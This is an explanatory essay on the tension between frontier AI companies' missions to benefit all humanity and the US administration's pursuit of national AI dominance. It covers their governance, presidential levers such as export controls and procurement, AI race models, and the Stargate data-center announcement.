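# AI Company Leaders and the White House: National Goals and the Promise to Benefit All Humanity

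## What the companies promised and what powers the President holds over them

The leading American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each say in some form that their purpose is to make advanced AI benefit all people, not only their owners or their country. They also depend on the US executive branch, which consists of the President, the White House staff and the federal departments and agencies. Its officials buy AI products, decide which ones can be exported, and can speed up or delay the construction of data centers. Since January 2025, the administration's declared goal has been American dominance in AI.

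OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are the main American frontier AI companies, meaning firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Since 29 September 2026, the US government has officially called artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. The name does not mean that a system exceeds human ability.

### The mission texts

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from donors. OpenAI promised in its launch announcement to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders thought its nonprofit status made this promise believable, because a nonprofit could build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. They also said they would share any patents with the world.

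The copy of that announcement now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely" from a sentence hoping for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the full sentence on the day of the announcement, and the same wording appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). One missing word is weak evidence that OpenAI's purpose changed. Its tax filings are somewhat better evidence. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the versions of the mission statement that OpenAI gave the tax authorities and found that in 2024 it cut several sentences down to one, with no mention of safety. But OpenAI had set out its safety commitments elsewhere, so the filing does not show that it dropped them.

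OpenAI made the fullest statement of this promise in its 2018 Charter. It said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and company directors ordinarily owe it to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI also committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", with no exception for friendly governments.

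The Charter's best-known pledge concerns a race dynamic, in which competitors cut safety effort because they fear that a rival will finish first. OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival's success within two years. OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a rival qualifies and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It also did not limit the pledge to American projects. Read literally, the pledge could require OpenAI to help a foreign laboratory reach AGI first, which is hard to reconcile with any policy of national dominance.

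But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI turns out. This gives the company a mission-based reason to seek capital, chips and electricity, and therefore the government's goodwill.

OpenAI's language had changed by 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the mission sentence and added five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and wrote that AI companies alone should not make the key decisions. He left out the Charter's fiduciary duty to humanity and its pledge to assist a rival. The nearest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects on serious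 safety problems before it proceeds. This covers more parties than the old pledge but is less binding. OpenAI (2026) repeated the five principles in its June policy agenda. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described viewing AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses, whereas the Charter does not mention any nation's interest.

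Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, put its purpose into its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company. In the first version, the purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (see also Willison, 2026). Later certificates refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit, which is still the purpose in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned public sale of shares.

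Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the shortest text. Its *Finding humour in AI* gives its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and elsewhere it says it works to ensure that AI "benefits everyone".

None of these mission statements commits a company to a particular form of benefit sharing, meaning arrangements that give access to AI or a share of its gains to people outside the company or country that developed it. A company can therefore present almost any sale abroad as part of its mission, and outsiders have little basis in the text for disputing this.

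### Who can enforce a mission

Nobody outside the company can enforce Google DeepMind's mission. The laboratory belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, and the mission is a statement on a website.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Anthropic explained to investors that its directors must balance that purpose, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. This duty is weaker than a primary duty to humanity. Delaware law, which governs the company, lets only shareholders with a sizeable stake sue to enforce this duty. Anthropic has acknowledged that public benefit status does not make directors accountable to the public.

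Partly for that reason it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Just before the share sale closes, Anthropic will also issue a special share to a company that its seven co-founders control. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, though not on the directors whom the trust elects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body", and concluded from the filing that founders and employees acting together can overrule it. If so, they have the final say on how Anthropic pursues humanity's long-term benefit.

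OpenAI has more outside supervision because it started as a charity. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In 2024, OpenAI proposed to become a conventional public benefit corporation alongside a separate philanthropic nonprofit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, pointed out that this nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, and OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

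The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the new company and Microsoft held 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Control rests on a special class of stock that lets the nonprofit alone appoint the company's directors. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained several further conditions:

- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and must use the principles of the 2018 Charter to carry it out. So the pledge to assist a safer rival still has some standing, although Altman's newer principles omit it.
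- On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the nonprofit to give the state 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of the company's mission or a move of headquarters out of California. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Although the contract is meant to protect a mission to benefit all humanity, California also bargained for its own residents. Much of the preamble concerns jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's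 commitment to "its home state".

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI is "illusory", since there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The overlap between the two boards supports this objection. Delaware required only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, and allowed a year to arrange it. The nonprofit also depends on the company for income. OpenAI says the nonprofit's stake, which is to pay for an initial $25 billion commitment to health and other work, becomes more valuable as the business succeeds. OpenAI regards this as aligning its mission with its commercial success, but it also means that a nonprofit director who blocks a lucrative deal reduces the nonprofit's own funds.

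In a paper described by Fortune (2026), the legal scholar Jesse Fried and co-authors argued that people with the power to protect a company's mission may harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever. Fried does not think the restructuring solved this problem at OpenAI.

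Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued, claiming that Altman, Brockman and the company had abandoned the original mission for profit. He missed the closing arguments because he was in Beijing with President Trump's delegation. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and they did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to DW. Musk told his followers that he would appeal, though the judge expected an appeal to be difficult, the Miami Herald reported. The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI has been faithful to its mission, and enforcement rests mainly with two state officials, whom people outside the United States cannot vote for. Neither state's conditions mention military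 contracts, foreign sales or dealings with the President.

### The President's means of influence

The executive branch has many more tools, and can use most of them without asking Congress for a new law.

- Executive orders are written instructions from the President to federal agencies. They bind the agencies but cannot by themselves create new law for private companies, and an order alone does not normally achieve federal pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
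- Through purchasing, the government rewards a supplier with contracts or cuts it off. In February 2026 the President ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as the company told investors in a prospectus described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).
- A supply-chain risk designation is a federal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of that supplier's products in government work. The Pentagon applied one to Anthropic.
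- Export controls let the Commerce Department forbid, license or attach conditions to sales abroad of goods such as AI chips. They can reach models too. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions.
- Data centers often need federal permits, and agencies can hurry or delay the reviews, or lease out federal land to build on. Trump offered to smooth the way for Stargate, the data-center venture of OpenAI and its partners, at its White House launch in January 2025.
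- Antitrust enforcement allows the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate companies and to sue to stop mergers or agreements that reduce competition.
- By taking an ownership stake the government becomes a shareholder with an interest in one company's success. In August 2025 it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.
- In diplomacy, the President can put a company's products into a trade deal, press a foreign government to drop a rule the company dislikes, or give its chief executive a seat on a state visit.
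- Public praise or attack costs nothing and can move customers and investors. In September 2026 Trump mockingly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "perfect little angel" on his social network.

Industrial policy is the usual name for a government's combined use of permits, trade rules, public money and ownership stakes to build up a chosen domestic industry.

Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visas for its staff, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and warned of possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. Lawyers list even unlikely risks in such filings because investors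 can sue over omissions, so the list is poor evidence of what officials intend. But some of the risks had already happened, including the February order, the Pentagon's designation and the June export restrictions. Anthropic added that it expects to continue its political advocacy.

These tools are powerful largely because officials can use them quickly and at their own discretion. A company can challenge an order in court, and sometimes win, but it may lose customers in the months before a ruling. Officials can also influence a company without acting, because an executive who needs a permit or an export license may keep quiet about other matters. This influence leaves few traces, so the public record probably understates it.

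### The starting point in January 2025

Under President Biden, federal AI policy centered on safety. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test models before release, share information about risks and protect their models from theft, with no penalty for breaking them. Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further, using an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety-test results to the government. His Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and which still tests AI models. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to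 American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gives three purposes for that dominance: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Because the first doesn't name a country, defenders of the policy can fairly cite it when critics call the goal purely national.

From then on, each dealing between a company and the White House raises the same questions. What did the company and the government each want, and what did each get? Who outside the United States gained or lost by it, and did anyone consult them? Did the mission change what the company did? The last question is the hardest to answer. A speech about humanity is weak evidence, since a firm with no mission could give one. Better evidence is that the company refused a contract, gave up a sale or quarrelled publicly with the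 President when an ordinary business would have avoided doing so. Even then, the company may have had commercial reasons, such as protecting its reputation with customers or keeping its staff loyal, and those need to be ruled out before its decision can be attributed to the mission.

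## Can American leadership in AI benefit everyone? The arguments on both sides

A company can promise to benefit all people and work with a government that seeks national dominance without contradicting itself, if it believes that leadership by the United States and its allies is the best route to a good outcome for everyone. Altman and Amodei both argued for that belief in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and his administration has since made its own version of the argument. The argument depends on three claims: some country will lead in AI, a democracy is the safest leader, and the gains will spread from that country to everyone else.

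### The case for a national route

Altman made the case most starkly in the Washington Post in July 2024, arguing that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits and open up access to it, or authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He thought the American lead was real but insecure, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the United States. If they succeeded, he warned, they would keep the scientific and medical gains to themselves, force American companies to hand over user data, and build new cyberweapons. He called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries.

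Altman listed four tasks for American government and industry: protect AI models from theft, build many more data centers and power plants, set clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and create new international bodies to agree on norms. The building program would plainly help OpenAI, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also noted an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman also proposed a role for the global south, an investment fund to help countries that accept "democratic AI" rules pay for computing capacity, and a continuing dialogue with China. The dialogue is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is "no third option", since an agreement with China would be one.

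Amodei was more pessimistic in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace by itself, because it improves propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He therefore argued that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that secures the AI supply chain, develops the technology quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy (the "carrot"). Under this plan, even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain and giving up competition with democracies.

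Amodei gave more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. Under his updated plan, coalition members would share chips freely with each other, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

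The administration also says that other countries will gain, mainly through trade. Trump's July 2025 executive order on AI exports made it White House policy to "preserve and extend American leadership in AI" by supporting the use of American AI worldwide. His AI Action Plan, released the same month, offered the full range of American AI technology to allies that join "America's AI Alliance", according to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. President Biden had put more weight on restricting chip exports, and his final proposal provoked a backlash from allies, as CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out.

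At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" (New Kerala, *US Unveils AI Sovereignty Push at India Summit, Targets Global Tech Leadership*). On this view, a country gains from AI by adopting the best tools quickly, and international regulators would only hinder this. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026).

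Amodei and the administration disagree about how to spread the gains from AI. In his 2026 essay, Amodei criticized the instinct to treat AI as trade policy and to "diffuse our technology stack around the world". He compares AI to nuclear weapons and wants the member countries in his plan to decide together who gets the chips. The administration offers more to buyers that are not democracies, and Amodei's plan would require more from the countries that benefit.

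A separate argument is about legitimacy and does not depend on any forecast about AI. It holds that if a technology will shape a country's economy and defense, citizens should be able to vote out the people who decide what it is for. American voters chose the President, but nobody elected Altman or Amodei to act for the country or for humanity. A chief executive who refuses a government's request in the name of humanity is therefore putting his own judgment in place of the public's. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, raises a related worry in her book *The Tech Coup*, which Etzioni summarizes in a GeekWire column as the concern that unelected companies now perform functions that once belonged to governments.

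Amodei accepts much of this. He would give governments the power to block dangerous models after independent testing. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) called this proposal an important argument. But Amodei also thinks AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that both therefore need checks on their power.

The argument from legitimacy is strongest when a legislature made the decision, and much weaker when an official made it alone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) relies on this distinction. The company obeyed the June export order but objected that the government should block models only through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts. American officials also get their authority from elections in which only Americans vote.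 That makes them the right people to decide what AI should do for the United States, but not obviously what it should do for everyone else.

### How a race can make everyone less safe

The claim that someone will lead can be self-fulfilling, because governments that believe it have a reason to race. In 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). OpenAI was worried about the danger of this kind of race dynamic when it wrote its Charter.

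Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five variables:

- The number of teams is n.
- Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
- The value of µ represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.
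- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

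Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If both choose total safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Since winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, this raises its expected utility by about 0.01. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster if the team wins. It wins about half the time, so this risk lowers its expected utility by about 0.005. The team's net gain is about 0.005, and its rival has the same reason to cut safety.

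Both teams keep cutting safety until s = 0.5. Winning is then worth only 0.5, so another cut of 0.01 would gain a team 0.005 and lose it 0.005, and neither has a reason to go further. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 at total safety to 0.25.

In this version of the model, each team's safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams, either halving the enmity or doubling µ reduces it to zero.

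Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. For two teams with µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More information raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but if its lead is narrow, it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, again up to a maximum of 1.

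Defenders of American leadership can use this last result, since a team with a long lead can be careful and still win. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, which makes the leader's safety level 0.8. If chip restrictions lengthen the lead to 0.5 and change nothing else, the leader can choose total safety. But if the restrictions also raise enmity to 1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.5. An entente that denies chips to its adversaries and seeks military superiority over them would probably increase both the lead and the enmity, and the model does not determine which would increase more.

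Several of the model's assumptions fail for real companies and states:

- The race has one finish line and one winner. Frontier AI companies release one model after another, often of similar quality, and rivals can copy or steal their work. A smaller prize for finishing first gives less reason to cut corners.
- Safety always slows a team down. This is partly realistic. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and has said that this carries real costs with customers. But customers also pay for reliable products, so some safety work helps a company compete.
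- The teams answer to nobody. In reality, American companies race each other as well as China, and the US government can stop any of them.
- The teams make no agreements. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. OpenAI's Charter pledge to assist a safer rival is, in the model's terms, a promise of low enmity.
- Only the teams' payoffs count. Someone in Kenya or Peru may not care which team wins but would still suffer the disaster.

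*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer model that fits governments better. Two states each choose either to race toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest, and if neither does, both race. In between, either both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier. But Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a pause currently looks limited, and their 15% comes from surveys of experts who disagree widely.

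### Whether winning would defeat the purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that a race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. They criticized the idea of racing on its own terms by accepting both assumptions and examining what would follow.

- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centers before it finished. If they could steal the technology instead, they would have less reason to attack, but the American lead would disappear.
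- A system that could defeat the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. The rapid progress needed for such an advantage would also leave them little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. The United States could then win the race and lose the democracy that it raced to protect.

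Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do so. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But the numbers are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Much of the disagreement about an entente is therefore about how valuable a solo victory would be.

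One reply from supporters of American leadership is that a country can lead without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman agree that it can keep a general technological advantage without such a race, so their criticism does not apply to every policy of leadership. It does apply to Amodei's original entente plan, because he wanted "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman warned that such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear an American project. The physicist Max Tegmark has also attacked the entente as contrary to US national security interests, whatever one's ethical views.

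Supporters can also doubt that anyone would start a war over data centers. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race but share some of this doubt, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think an attack could become more plausible if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

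The most common reply is that China will continue whatever the United States does. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that if the United States stopped alone, China would gain an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cited Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Both can be right, since one company's plan is not a national program. The institute's argument is against stopping alone, whereas Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that each side can verify. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be too large to hide.

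Katzke and Futerman also gave an example in which national and universal aims diverge. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government that puts its own survival first might regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, and would therefore build its own. For most of the world's people, those two outcomes are very different. A company that took a humanity-wide mission literally would have to weigh them separately, and might refuse to build a system that its government had sound national reasons to want.

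### When the leading democracy behaves badly

Whether a democracy is the safest leader in AI depends on how it behaves. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacked Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a US government that the magazine accused of invading one country and trying to starve another. Even readers who reject that account of American foreign policy can accept the underlying point that "democratic AI" describes who controls a system, and that a democratic government can use it to harm people who have no vote.

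Defenders answer that the United States should be compared with the countries that might lead instead. Americans can vote out their government, sue it and criticize it in the press, while citizens of an autocracy have much weaker means of correcting theirs. This is a good answer for Americans, but these checks give less protection to foreigners, who cannot vote in US elections and whose interests American voters may ignore.

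Amodei has also proposed limits on democratic governments. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and put those used abroad under the oversight of courts, legislatures and senior commanders. He would stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis, a practice he says current law allows. Coalition members would need similar safeguards, so the United States would not yet meet the standard he sets for others. Most of these protections are for a country's own citizens.

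### Three meanings of "benefit all humanity"

Whether the gains spread depends on what counts as a gain. People outside the United States could get access to AI products, a share of the income, or a say in decisions. A country might get the first without the others, if it has excellent American chatbots but earns nothing from them and has no influence over how they work.

Access is the easiest to provide, because companies profit from it. Technology can spread without charity. Amodei's example is cell phones, which reached much of sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, but said this would take a huge effort by governments, charities and AI companies.

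In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign access to American AI when it barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). The order came one day after Amodei published his plan for sharing AI's benefits, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A general shutdown followed, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained Mythos before foreign customers did (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

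The administration can reply that it feared hostile users would bypass the models' safeguards, that the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and that Anthropic's other models stayed available. These points make the episode poor evidence that the United States will keep AI from the world, but it still strongly suggests that foreigners' access depends on American officials, who do not have to consult them.

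A share of the income would mean more to people who cannot afford the products. Amodei compares annual output of about $2,000 per person in sub-Saharan Africa with about $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poorer countries, which would raise output per person from $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years if population stayed constant. He says this would not happen by default.

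"The Windfall Clause", published in 2020 by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a way to share income directly. An AI company would make a binding promise, in advance, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the common good. The threshold would be a proportion of world economic output, and the company would give a larger share as its profits grew. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so a threshold of 1% would apply only to annual profits above $1 trillion. A company gives up very little by signing before anyone knows who will make such profits, but it would have much more to lose by agreeing once it was already making them.

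This would be hard to enforce, since a company that rich could move its profits or hire the best lawyers, and its own government might want to tax the money or keep it in the country. Someone would also have to decide who receives the money. OpenAI's nonprofit is similar in that its funds grow with the company's success, but its directors choose how to spend them, and people in other countries have no claim on them.

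Altman's proposed investment fund would help countries build computing capacity if they accepted democratic AI rules. That capacity could bring them income as well as access. Amodei's 2026 plan for sharing benefits is mostly about access. For example, he suggests that countries coordinate their approval of medicines so that drugs developed with AI reach patients sooner.

Governments and companies have done least to give foreigners a say in decisions. Sovereignty in Kratsios's sense lets a country choose which products to use, but gives it no part in deciding what American models refuse to do, which customers can have them, or when Washington may cut off the supply. The United States did endorse the Delhi summit declaration, and Brookings (2026) took this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary international cooperation.

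Amodei's coalition might give member governments more influence over shared rules, but countries that joined later would have to meet the founders' standards. People in China and other autocracies would fare worst. If their rulers, whom they did not choose, stayed outside the coalition, these people would lose access to its chips and most of its benefits. Amodei argues that exclusion will eventually persuade those rulers to join. Until they do, a mission to benefit all humanity would leave out more than a billion people because of their governments' decisions.

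## Stargate and federal help for data centers

Stargate was the first large project that the new administration and a frontier AI company presented together. On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced the new company at the White House with Sam Altman, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It would build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) said the company would invest at least $500 billion and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". Son said the partners would start by investing $100 billion and aimed to reach $500 billion within four years.

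Trump announced no federal money, but he said he would use emergency declarations to speed up construction and would let the companies generate electricity at their own sites. When a reporter asked whether he would cancel an order President Biden had signed a week earlier, which opened federal land to data centers, Trump replied, "No, I wouldn't do that."

The first equity came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. All three executives nevertheless credited the President. Ellison said the project would "simply be impossible" without him, then said moments later that the first data centers were already under construction in Texas. Work at that site, in Abilene, began in June 2024, five months before the election, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Stargate* (2025), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. *How Sam Altman Sidestepped Elon Musk to Win Over Donald Trump*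 reports that Altman and his partners had worked on the deal for months and timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit. In *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*, Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told Nover that the event was mostly about "branding it with the White House imprimatur".

Son told Trump, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won." This is weak evidence that the election caused the investment, because an investor who wants a President's goodwill has good reason to say it. It could still be true of the size of SoftBank's pledge, even though the Abilene site came first. Son had promised Trump $100 billion in December, and Trump had asked him for $200 billion.

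Judging by the Abilene site, most of the 100,000 jobs would have to be in construction and manufacturing. Crusoe, the company building the site, promised local officials 357 full-time jobs once construction ends, at a campus with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) At the same ratio, Stargate's full target of 10 gigawatts would provide about 3,000 permanent jobs.

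### National and universal language

In its own statement that day, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI promised to "secure American leadership in AI", support the re-industrialization of the United States, and help protect the national security of America and its allies. It also promised "massive economic benefit for the entire world", without explaining how data centers in Texas would produce it, and ended the statement with its mission to build AGI for the benefit of all of humanity.

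The speakers at the White House described Stargate almost entirely in national terms. Trump called China a competitor, said he wanted the technology to stay "in this country", and claimed that the money would normally have gone to China or elsewhere. Altman was pleased that AGI would "get built here", with "a new industry centered here". Only Son spoke of mankind. When Trump asked about medicine, Altman predicted that AI would cure diseases at an unprecedented rate, which could help people everywhere, but he did not say how they would get the treatments. Altman's remarks suggest that he thought the national case was the one to make at a President's event, though a few sentences reveal little about what he believes.

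In November 2025, Anthropic similarly announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York, and presented it as support for the administration's AI Action Plan.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, doubted that Stargate would give the United States a lasting lead. He wrote that, barring something like a war, China would have its own superintelligence no more than a year after the United States, so Americans needed a plan for a world with several AI powers. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever*, also quoted Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face, who argued that such spending concentrates power among the wealthiest and diverts resources from problems that existing technology could solve.

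### Musk as adviser and rival

Elon Musk attacked the plan within hours, writing that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Musk was then a White House adviser and had been a major funder of Trump's campaign. He also owned xAI, which competed directly with OpenAI and later became part of SpaceXAI. Altman replied that the claim was wrong, "as you surely know", and invited Musk to visit the first site. He added that what was good for the country wasn't always best for Musk's companies, and that he hoped Musk would mostly put America first in his new role.

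Altman appealed to patriotism in his reply to Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI to benefit humanity. This was a sensible choice because Musk was by then suing OpenAI for abandoning that mission, and an appeal to humanity would have invited the same argument again.

Musk's two roles created an obvious conflict of interest, since he could use his access to the President against a competitor. But his criticism of Stargate did not sway the White House. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told Americans to take the word of Trump and the chief executives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* that Trump said he wasn't upset, because Musk "hates one of the people in the deal". Letting Trump take credit for the project may have helped OpenAI, because he could hardly disown it a day later.

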